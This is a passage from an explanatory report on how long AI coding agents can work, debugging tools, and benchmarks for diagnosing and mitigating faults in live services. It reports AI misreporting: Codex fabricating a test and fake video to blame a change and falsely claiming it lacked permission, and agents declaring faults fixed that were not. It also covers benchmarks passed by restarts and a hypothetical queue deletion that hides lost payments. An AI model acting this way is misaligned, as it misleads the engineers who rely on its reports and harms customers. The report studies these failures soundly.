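| Doubling time | Even odds on a month, from 16 hours | 80% on a month, from 16 hours | Even odds on a month, from 40 hours | 80% on a month, from 40 hours |
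|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | January 2028 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | April 2029 | November 2027 | October 2028 |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031, AI would have even odds of completing a one-month task. Most of the even-odds dates in the table are earlier because horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend.

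*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends the trend to tasks of a week, a month and a year. It estimates a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times, but notes that this range leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The dates in the table leave out the same uncertainty. They also apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas the engineers looking for the search-index fault had to work out which data they needed.

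### Checking the half-life against measured horizons

Researchers can test Ord's rule without waiting for longer tasks. If the risk of failure is constant, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

METR originally put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, so the rule predicts 93 minutes for 80% success. The reported figure was 27 minutes. The rule also gives too high a figure for two older models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original scores for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For o3, the scores were 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 30 minutes at 80%.

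On these figures, success starts to fall earlier than it would under a constant risk of failure. A curve that falls early but still passes through 50% at the same point can be flatter afterwards, so long tasks may succeed more often than constant risk would imply. Fitting METR's logistic formula to the two Opus 4.5 figures gives a β of about 0.58. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the same β would have a 37% chance of completing a 40-hour week of work, compared with 18% under Ord's rule, and a 20% chance of completing a month, compared with 0.07%.

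The flatter curve also makes high reliability harder to reach. An 80% chance of completing the month-long job would require a horizon of about 1,800 hours, which is almost seven doublings from 16 hours instead of five. At four months per doubling, this delays the date from January 2028 to August 2028. Occasional success on a month-long job would therefore come much sooner than Ord's rule suggests, and dependable success somewhat later.

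One likely reason for the mismatch is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR says that on tasks of roughly one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would have had about the same chance on all of them.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a flat curve even if Ord's rule holds for each kind. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 64 hours on half of all tasks, because they resemble its training data, and one hour on the other half. Its combined 50% horizon would be about 4 hours 25 minutes and its 80% horizon 43 minutes, a ratio of six to one. On 40-hour tasks it would still succeed 32% of the time, almost entirely on the familiar kind. Applying Ord's rule to the 50% horizon alone would predict 0.2%.

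Steven Byrnes expected something close to this when he distinguished month-long tasks that resemble something online from those that require new concepts. If he is right, the 20% of month-long tasks expected to succeed might be mostly large but familiar programming projects, and the chance of fixing a fault like the one in the search index could still be close to zero.

The mismatch doesn't rule out a constant risk within one type of work, but it means that a single half-life for each agent predicts success poorly across the whole range of tasks. The 80% figures also have weaknesses, because METR reads them off the fitted curve instead of counting successes at that length. A few odd failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is also within the range where the reanalysis found a kink. Nobody has timed enough people on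 month-long tasks to show which curve is more accurate at 167 hours, where the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 300.

### Two forecasts from 2023

When Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the subject in 2023, the best model could do software tasks of about four minutes. Ngo expected that AI systems would be able to stay coherent over several days in six or seven years, around 2029 or 2030. Kokotajlo expected each further increase in length to take less time than the one before.

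On METR's tasks, AI reached the level of several days earlier than Ngo forecast. METR's chart reached sixteen hours, or two working days, about three years after the exchange. However, Ngo's t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, which is a much higher standard than a 50% success rate on software problems. METR's results show that he was too cautious about software, but they don't settle his forecast for other work.

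Kokotajlo was right that growth would speed up. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023, it would have reached a little over four hours by September 2026. The reported horizon of a work week is more than nine times as long, which implies an average doubling time of about four and a half months.

It is less clear whether growth is still accelerating. METR's January figure for the doubling time is 89 days, just under three months, and the figure reported in November is 3.6 months. They come from different task suites and periods, so the difference doesn't prove a slowdown. Both would fit a trend that became steeper once, around 2024, and has been roughly steady since. Kokotajlo's forecast requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

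### Would AGI have an unlimited horizon?

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has another reason to expect acceleration. If an AI could do any job that people can do, however long it takes them, its success rate would not fall to half at any task length, and its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. So if AGI in this sense arrives, the doublings must at some point come faster and faster.

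The argument is more plausible if projects beyond a certain length require no new abilities. If Ngo is right that people can split up almost any project of more than a year, an AI that had mastered year-long tasks could do a ten-year project piece by piece. Under Ord's rule, an infinite half-life means that the agent makes no fatal mistakes, perhaps because it notices and repairs its mistakes before they ruin the work.

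But people don't meet this standard. METR's skilled professionals failed in nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and months-long software projects also fail. If AGI means an AI with roughly the range of abilities of a capable person, its horizon could be long but finite. The argument works only if AGI is defined more strictly, as an AI that can do whatever any person or team has ever done.

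The measurements don't establish whether the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling at a steady rate or an accelerating one. METR compared its data up to March 2025 with a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and found that steady doubling fitted much better. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post saw strong evidence against the AI 2027 model in the fact that its accelerating line reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80% in early 2026, only a few months later than on the AI 2027 line.

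### Is 50% good enough?

An employee with a 50% success rate would probably not keep their job. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers the 50% mark one of the odd choices that spoil the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the task lengths are far shorter at 80%, and thinks people would still place too much confidence in them because the tasks are so unrealistic. Steve Newman had also asked for 80% in his bet about software tasks.

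METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, and it expects the same at higher levels. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones that are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also change the result completely.

This answer is good enough for someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving. If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, AI can do tasks of a given length with 80% success about nine months after it can do them with 50% success. The answer is less useful for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a month's work. A 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of 14 minutes under Ord's rule and 22 seconds on the flatter curve fitted to Opus 4.5, and no measurements exist to choose between them.

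An employer could only partly get around the problem by running the agent several times. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 failed on every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so repetition would have helped only with the tasks on which its results varied. Somebody must also be able to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy when a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but Newman's team needed a week or two to find out that a diagnosis was wrong.

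Agents do worse on work that companies give them than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore roughly two to four hours, while press accounts of METR's new suite put it at about a week for the best models. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

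In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's figures, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes from similar data at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap could arise because an employee who knows the code may finish in an hour what takes METR's contractors most of a day. Naam estimates that this effect accounts for up to a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

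## Finding the cause: debuggers, logging and questions to people

Unlike most software work, tracing a fault has only one right answer. Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts that someone writing a program can settle for any good result, but someone looking for a fault has to rule out explanations until one remains.

### The diagnostic loop

A diagnosis usually goes through the same steps several times:

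1. Reproduce the failure, so that it appears on demand.
2. List the explanations that fit everything known so far.
3. Choose the observation that would best separate them.
4. Make the observation and discard the explanations it contradicts.
5. Repeat until one explanation remains, then check that removing the supposed cause also removes the failure.

Suppose an online shop starts charging customers twice. Last week's version worked, and engineers have made 16 changes since then, one of which must be the cause. They can reproduce the failure by placing a test order. They build a version with only the first eight changes and place another order. If the shop charges twice for it, the cause is among the first eight changes, and otherwise it is among the last eight. Each test in this method, called bisecting, halves the number of possible causes, so four tests are enough.

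An even split works best when all the suspects are equally likely. If an observation divides n suspects into groups of a and n − a, the average number left afterwards is (a² + (n − a)²)/n. Splitting 16 suspects evenly leaves eight, while an observation that can only confirm or clear a single change leaves 14 on average. Checking the changes one at a time takes 8.4 tests on average instead of four. If each observation took a week and a half, as in the search-index case, checking them one at a time would take more than twelve weeks on average instead of six. When some suspects are likelier than others, the engineer should try to divide the total probability evenly, rather than the number of suspects.

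The method also needs a reliable way to reproduce the fault. If the fault affected only half of all orders, a faulty version would pass a single test order half the time, and the engineers would then discard the wrong eight changes. Requiring five normal orders in a row before passing a version would reduce that risk to about 3%.

The best source of new evidence depends on the fault. A debugger is most useful when the engineer can reproduce the failure on demand on a machine they control. In the shop example, the engineer could pause the program just before the second charge and see which part of the code had triggered it. Pausing the live shop would stop it for every customer, and a pause can also hide a fault that depends on timing.

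Logging works better than a debugger for live systems, rare failures and patterns that show up only across many runs. But somebody has to decide in advance what to record and then wait for the failure to happen again.

Other facts are known only to people. A customer may remember pressing the button twice, and a colleague may know that the shop is supposed to charge a deposit separately. Newman adds that faults are especially hard to trace when they involve somebody else's system, such as a cloud service that returns a mysterious error message. The engineer may then have to search the web for the message and judge which explanation fits.

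### Experiments with debuggers

Most coding agents debug by adding print statements, running the program and reading the output. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do better with pdb, Python's standard debugger. Many of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent solves one by changing the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

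The basic agent could view files, rewrite code and run the tests. A second version could also use pdb. Both had at most 50 steps and ten rewrites for each task.

One task used a real bug from an early version of debug-gym's own editing tool. The tool subtracted one from each line number because people count lines from one and Python counts from zero. A request to edit line 0 therefore became a request to edit line −1, which in Python means the last line of the file. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set a breakpoint (a line at which the program pauses), printed several variables, and then fixed the bug with a single rewrite. GPT-4o kept rewriting the same few lines without working out the cause.

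The debugger, pdb, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 37.2% to 48.4%, while GPT-4o's fell slightly. When pdb became available only after five rewrites, every model beat its basic version, and Claude reached 52.1%. The basic agent had no shell, the command line through which most coding agents run programs. Since pdb can execute any Python code, it also gave the agent its first easy way to run small experiments. Yuan and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of debugging from the effect of running experiments.

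In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) compared an agent that had a shell with one that had pdb instead, on 500 SWE-bench tasks, with three runs of each. With a shell, two openly available models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, each solved 56.7% of the tasks. With only the debugger, Nemotron solved 49.6% and GPT-OSS 40.3%. Giving the agents both tools raised the scores by less than 1.5 percentage points.

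Magnuson and colleagues also asked whether a debugger helps with different faults from those a shell agent can fix. In any one pair of runs, each agent solved some tasks that the other missed. But two runs of the same agent also solve different tasks, just by chance. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that at least one of two runs succeeds:

P(at least one success) = 1 − P(first run fails) × P(second run fails)

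For example, if the shell agent failed a task in one of three runs and the debugger agent failed it in two of three, the estimated chance that one run of each would solve it is 1 − (1/3 × 2/3), or 78%. Averaged over all the tasks, two shell runs solved more than one run of each agent, 62.7% against 60.3% with Nemotron and 64.7% against 60.0% with GPT-OSS.

Single runs can easily lead to the opposite conclusion. In Magnuson and colleagues' pilot study, which ran each agent once, Nemotron did slightly better with the debugger (57.0%) than with the shell (55.6%).

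Debuggers might still help agents if they were easier for a language model to use. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) calls it naive to simply plug in pdb, which was made for people, and proposes an interface designed for agents. An earlier system, InspectCoder, put a layer of software between the agent and pdb to keep track of the debugger's state. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that InspectCoder's repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7% without that layer.

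Daxerer and colleagues tested newer models on a narrower task. They put 610 single-line faults into 144 solutions to programming puzzles, and the agent had to name the faulty line. In one program that finds the best profit from a list of share prices, they changed a minus sign to a plus, so it added the purchase price instead of subtracting it. To make it harder for the agent to rely on memory of published solutions, they also rewrote the programs in five ways, such as by renaming variables or restructuring loops, without changing what the programs did.

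Agents based on the models Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults in the rewritten programs just by reading the code. When the researchers encouraged them to run the code and use a debugger, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 avoided about 60% of the errors they had made by reading alone, but the agents processed 15 to 27 times as much text. When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on these programs. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 still got most of the benefit, mainly by running short test scripts.

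| Experiment | What the agent had already | Model | Success without debugger | Success with debugger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, repair | No shell | GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% |
| | | o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% |
| Magnuson and colleagues, repair | Shell | GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| | | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Daxerer and colleagues, finding the line in rewritten programs | Source code only | Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.8% |
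| | | Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| | | Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The gains are small partly because models have become better at working out what a program does without running it. Daxerer and colleagues note that earlier models correctly predicted the output of short Python functions 46% to 81% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% for recent ones.

These experiments support letting an agent choose its own tools in a sustained-work test. They are much weaker evidence about whether a debugger would help with the hardest faults. Daxerer and colleagues' faulty programs were typically about 13 lines long and came with an exact description of what they should do. In Magnuson and colleagues' study, only 22 of the 500 correct repairs changed three or more files, and the agents could run the failing tests from the start, so the researchers had already reproduced the failure for them.

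### Root causes in large running systems

An agent can read all of a 13-line program, but not all the records a large online service keeps of its own activity. These records, called telemetry, include logs, which list events; metrics, which are regular measurements such as memory use; and traces, which follow a single request from one part of the system to the next.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether a model can find root causes in such data. It contains 335 failures from three companies' systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The agent receives about two gigabytes of data covering a half-hour window and has to identify one or two root causes (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). Depending on the question, it must name the faulty component, the reason it failed or the time the trouble began, to within a minute.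 The agent gets full marks only if every requested item is correct.

In January 2025 the best system on Microsoft's leaderboard, RCA-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) tested newer models on the most recent fifth of the failures from each of the three systems. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, ranked the complete correct answer first in 57.1% of the bank's cases, 54.5% of the telecom company's and 23.2% of the online market's. In RCA-Agent, which Microsoft had designed for this benchmark, the same model did no better on the online market's cases and much worse on the other two systems' cases.

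The subset can't be compared exactly with 2025, and the samples are small. The telecom scores rise in steps of 9.1 points, which implies only 11 test cases. The wide gap between the bank and the market shows why an average can mislead. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that engineers often treat the method with the best overall score as a recommendation for their own system.

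A newer benchmark uses incidents on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), developed with IBM, gives the agent a shell and a snapshot of each of 59 incidents. In one of them, users see errors on a website. The alerts show when the trouble started, and the traces and logs narrow the problem to traffic reaching the site's front end. The agent has to name the network rule that blocks this traffic, which appears in a configuration file.

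On ITBench-AA, an agent that misses any true cause of an incident scores zero on that incident. Otherwise its score is the share of its answers that are true causes, so an agent that names the one true cause along with three symptoms scores 25%. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the later results on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%.

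Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that investigated too much tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

Other studies found agents stopping too early or failing to change direction. Gopal and Krishnan observed that the agent supplied with OpenRCA often left files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that confirmed the connections between services were working but didn't check the gateway or the configuration. Other agents found useful evidence but gave it too little weight. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) sorted the reasoning failures of six models into 16 common types.

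A strict procedure does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 a fixed five-step procedure that required it to list every anomaly, group them, analyze each group, select the causes and review the selection. On one set of cases from the online market, it solved 11 with the procedure and 22 without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Part of the trouble seems to have been a rule that favored whichever anomaly began first. GPT-5.2 solved eight more cases when they dropped only that rule.

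Agents can also name the right cause without tracing how it led to the failure. OpenRCA 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, checks the path from the cause to the symptoms as well as the final answer. According to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), agents identified a correct root-cause service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. Code repair has a similar problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, reached the repair through a chaotic or unverified process. Most benchmarks give full marks for a lucky guess, but in a real service, an engineer who can't explain how the fault caused the failure has less reason to expect a repair to last.

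OpenRCA and ITBench-AA use recordings of past failures. The agent can choose what to read but, unlike in benchmarks that require repairing a live system, it can't add logging, wait for new data or test a change. An agent could therefore score 100% on both benchmarks without deciding what new information to record, which was the decisive step in the search-index case.

### Information that only people have

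To measure whether an agent asks good questions, an examiner can run the same task in three ways: with all the details, with some of them removed, and with those details removed but a person or a simulated user available to supply them on request. The difference between the first two results is the most that questions about those details could gain. The third result shows how much of it the agent recovers:

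share recovered = (success with questions − success without details) / (success with all details − success without details)

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) provides results for the first two conditions. Its 200 tasks ask an agent to find and fix bugs in real web applications. Given only an open-ended request, the best of 15 agents succeeded on 59.0% of the tasks, and nine agents succeeded on fewer than half. Five agents were also tested with a detailed description of the bug instead, and each succeeded about 96% of the time.

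A good description would therefore raise the success rate of an agent that starts at 59% by about 37 percentage points. If the agent could question a user and its success rate rose to 75%, its questions would have recovered 16 of those 37 points, or 43%. But SWEeper-Bench supplies the description automatically, so it doesn't show which agents would have asked for it.

Agents also benefit from the kind of knowledge that experienced staff have about their own system. Gopal and Krishnan used a language model to compare an agent's failed diagnoses with the correct answers and write rules linking patterns in the telemetry to faults. On a second installation of the same online market, these rules raised the agent's success rate from 14.1% (11 cases) to 35.9% (28 cases). Rules written by hand raised it to 24.4%. Rules that a model wrote without seeing any measurements raised it to only 19.2%, which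 suggests that much of the benefit came from details of how this system behaves when it fails.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* collected similar knowledge from the people who used its diagnostic agent. After each diagnosis, a user said whether it was right and what the actual cause had been. The system turned this feedback into notes, such as a warning not to base a diagnosis only on the number of open database sessions, which varies with normal use. Across four models and two benchmarks, average accuracy was 59.0% with the notes and 41.4% without them. Showing a plain coding agent three similar past cases raised its accuracy only from 36.1% to 38.4%.

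Answers to good questions could therefore help a great deal, but in these experiments the agent receives the information automatically. In real work, an agent would have to notice that it lacked information, work out who could provide it and decide whether the answer was worth interrupting them for.

The agent would also need to know how much to explain. Newman points out in Second Thoughts that how a programmer asks a colleague about some code depends on whether the colleague wrote it or discussed it with the programmer the day before. He argued in 2023 that an AI would need to remember what each person already knows. A test of questioning should therefore include people with different knowledge, and it should count interruptions as well as successes, because an agent could otherwise score well by asking everybody about everything.

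### A 15-year-old bug

Scott Shambaugh's account of a bug in matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, shows how much a person can contribute to an agent's diagnosis. The bug, which had been open for 15 years, was that three-dimensional scatter plots didn't work on logarithmic scales. Shambaugh, who helps maintain this part of the library, writes in The Shamblog's *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes* that he had spent a full day on the bug with little progress and expected to need at least another week.

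The fix could have belonged in any of dozens of places across 20,000 lines of code, and it required knowing both 3D graphics and how the library handles scales. In January 2026, Shambaugh gave the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. He explained what he knew and what needed to change, and asked it to make a plan.

After 20 minutes the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. Shambaugh saw that the chart was still wrong and told the agent that some transformations must be missing. After four or five rounds like this, and 50 minutes in total, the chart was correct. The fix depended on discovering that choosing a logarithmic scale automatically applied a two-dimensional transformation, in a part of the code far from the 3D graphics, so the data was being stretched twice.

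Shambaugh then spent a few more hours debugging and cleaning up the code, partly by hand and partly by instructing the agent, before he submitted it to the project. Matplotlib 3.11 includes the fix.

Shambaugh estimates that the agent took under an hour to do a job that would have taken an expert more than a week. The 15 years are calendar time and a poor measure of the difficulty. He considers the result to be intelligence "by any metric that matters" and believes AI has reached AGI.

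The case is a weaker test of autonomous diagnosis than the title suggests, though. Shambaugh already knew roughly what was missing, and he made the key observation in every round by looking at the chart. Without him, the agent would have stopped after 20 minutes with the wrong answer. It also never had to reproduce a rare failure or wait for data, because anyone could see the bug by drawing a chart. Shambaugh chose to write about this one success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

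### A fabricated reproduction

The software engineer Dan Luu describes a much worse experience in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In 2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a program's user interface. He gave it a range of dates and told it to bisect the changes made in that period.

Codex first named a change made after the end of that range, which could not have been the cause. When Luu objected, it named at least one more that was obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. He asked Codex to prove or disprove this theory, and it replied that it had written a test that confirmed the change was to blame.

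Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex wrongly claimed that it didn't have permission to use that environment and offered a video made another way. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu found it convincing but was still suspicious, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand. He discovered that the evidence was fake because Codex had built an artificial browser environment that only made it look as if the change had caused the bug.

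A false reproduction is especially harmful in a bisection because each step relies on the ones before it. A single wrong result sends the search into the half that doesn't contain the culprit. In the online shop example, finding the culprit among 16 changes took four tests. If each test independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only 66%.

The incident involved an older model, which Luu thinks was GPT-5.0 or 5.1. He gives no figure for how often this happens. He now uses agents heavily, including in a system that turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes. People review each fix, and so far they know of no case where the system tried to fix a nonexistent bug.

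Luu reduces false reports by having several independent agents try to confirm each bug. Giving the agents different roles, including a contrarian, worked better for the same time or money than asking the same question repeatedly. He also asks for a video or other evidence that a person can inspect, and has agents check both the video and the test code that produced it. Reading the code could have exposed the fake video of Luu's bug, which a reviewer might otherwise have accepted, because the code didn't use the real program's environment.

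## Deploying a fix or mitigation on a running system

When a live service fails, engineers often try to stop the harm before they know the cause. Good mitigations save customers hours of trouble, but others only hide the fault for a while.

### One fault, from alarm to repair

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service whose new release puts objects in a cache, a store of recently used data, and never deletes them. As memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to free space, and payments slow down. The checkout then repeats the slow requests, and the extra traffic slows the service further.

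Some invented numbers show what the engineers can do. Suppose 20 servers handle 1,000 payments a minute. Each server normally uses 2 GB of memory, the new release adds 1 GB an hour, and payments slow down at 6 GB. The engineers install the release at 8 a.m. and the alarm goes off at noon. They could:

- Restart the servers. Memory drops to 2 GB and payments speed up, but the slowdown returns at 4 p.m.
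- Restart them and add 20 more. Each server handles half as many payments, so its memory grows half as fast and the slowdown returns at 8 p.m.
- Limit traffic by refusing some requests. This relieves the servers, but some customers can't pay and memory keeps growing.
- Switch the cache off, if the developers built a switch for it. Memory stops growing, although every payment may take slightly longer.
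- Roll back to the previous version. This removes the leak along with everything else in the release, and it may be impossible if the release changed stored data in a way the old version can't read.

An incident continues for a while even after a rollback. If 12,000 payments are waiting and the service can process 1,200 a minute while 1,000 new ones arrive, the queue takes an hour to clear. The repeated requests may also have charged some customers twice, and somebody has to refund them. Meanwhile, the developers can fix the cache so that it deletes its oldest objects when it reaches a limit.

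### Releasing the repair in stages

Engineers often install a new version on a small share of machines first, a practice called a canary release. In the example, one of the 20 servers gets the repaired version and handles 5% of payments. The engineers compare its memory use, speed and errors with those of the other 19. If the repaired version does well, they install it on five servers and then on all 20. Otherwise they withdraw it.

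The difficult decision is how long to watch the repaired server. Suppose the repair overlooks one kind of object, and memory still grows by 0.1 GB an hour. After an hour the server uses 2.1 GB, which looks normal. It would reach 6 GB only after 40 hours, and by then the engineers might have installed the new version everywhere.

Rare errors also take time to appear. If the repaired version loses one payment in 10,000, the chance of at least one loss among n payments is:

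P(at least one loss) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

One server handles 3,000 payments an hour, so the chance of seeing a lost payment in the first hour is only 26%. Raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 payments, which is ten hours on one server or half an hour on all 20. Either way, about three customers would lose a payment. The small release limits the losses after that. If the engineers need another hour to notice and react, one server loses 0.3 more payments on average, while 20 servers lose six.

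These delays make deploying a patch harder to test than writing one. An examiner can grade a patch just by running tests on the finished code. To grade a deployment, the examiner has to keep the system running, supply realistic traffic, decide when to stop watching and check for irreversible damage. For example, an agent could clear the payment queue in a second by deleting it. Every measurement of speed would return to normal, but the shop would have lost 12,000 payments.

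### Benchmarks that break running services

AIOpsLab, an early benchmark from Microsoft Research, sets up applications made of many small services, generates traffic and introduces faults, as *RIVA* (2026) describes. It has 86 tasks, according to *AOI* (2026). The agent has to detect a problem in 32 of them, locate it in 28, name the root cause in 13 and mitigate it in 13. ITBench, the live counterpart of the diagnosis-only test from Artificial Analysis, has 42 scenarios of this kind.

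AIOpsLab and ITBench both check recovery loosely. A mitigation passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple program that keeps restarting services can therefore "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems without repairing anything.

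SREGym has 90 problems, including wrong settings, buggy code, failing disks and overloads that sustain themselves. In one overload problem, requests time out after 50 milliseconds and the application retries them up to 30 times. A brief shortage of computing power makes all requests time out at once, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the shortage ends. The agent has 30 minutes to fix each problem. It can read logs, metrics and traces, and run any command in kubectl, the standard tool for controlling Kubernetes. To pass, it has to remove the fault and restore the system to health.

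Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, had the best mitigation rate with the same model, 78.5%. No agent got both the diagnosis and the mitigation right in more than 60.7% of runs. Stratus did so in 63.7% of runs on the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but in only 17.9% of runs on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. Every agent's diagnoses also got worse when the researchers added harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated service that crashed and recovered by itself.

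An agent can stop a failure without understanding it. Agents tested on SREGym mitigated 22% to 62% of the failures they misdiagnosed, compared with 68% to 89% of those they diagnosed correctly. Some recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept trying fixes until the failure went away. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a valid fix. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) uses recorded incidents to test whether a diagnosis leads to a valid recovery plan, and accepts any of several equivalent plans. Fu and colleagues cite its finding that 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid action.

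Fu and colleagues designed Incident-Arena to catch repairs that don't last. Its 20 tasks use three business applications, one modeled on the workplace chat service Slack. The agent has an hour and a restricted set of commands. After it finishes, the benchmark keeps traffic running for three minutes and measures speed and errors. It also restarts the affected service or repeats whatever triggered the fault, and checks that the agent hasn't lost data or changed anything outside the permitted scope.

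GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, averaged over its reasoning settings, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The best single configuration passed 64.3%. Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 runs across all models, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped too early, while a queue was still draining or damaged records remained. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it changed a setting again after getting it right.

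A quick check can mislead an agent into reporting a fix that doesn't last. Fu and colleagues had a hidden process reintroduce a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time because a test happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

Real incidents can also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a service for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrive, with around six active at a time on average. The benchmark wakes the agent every two minutes. The agent's 19 tools include ones to restart, roll back, add capacity, switch features on or off, change settings and release patched code. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent has to repair it within that time.

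The best methods linked 77.5% of the faults to the right alerts, located 49.1% and repaired 2.4%. A fixed table of scripted responses, with no language model, achieved the 2.4% repair rate. Tian and colleagues also measured how many slow or failed requests users experienced. The results ranged from 77% to 151% of the level in a run where nobody intervened, so some agents made the service worse for users.

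The repair figure probably understates what agents can do. Tian and colleagues used two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and gave them at most 110 seconds per activation. In shorter runs with only five faults, each active until it was repaired or the run ended, one agent repaired half of the faults.

| Benchmark | Size | Time allowed | How it checks recovery | Best detection | Best location or diagnosis | Best mitigation |
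|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | 34 problems | 30 minutes | Fault gone and system healthy | Not scored | 76.5% | 83.3% |
| SREGym, all problems | 90 problems | 30 minutes | Fault gone and system healthy | Not scored | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | 90 minutes | Symptom gone until the fault's scheduled end | 77.5% | 49.1% | 2.4% |
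| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | 60 minutes | Normal service under traffic, repair survives a restart or new trigger | Not scored | Not scored | 59% |

The best scores in each row of the table often come from different agents, and SREGym's come from older models than Incident-Arena's. The table has no human score, but Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a test on live databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

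### What companies let agents change

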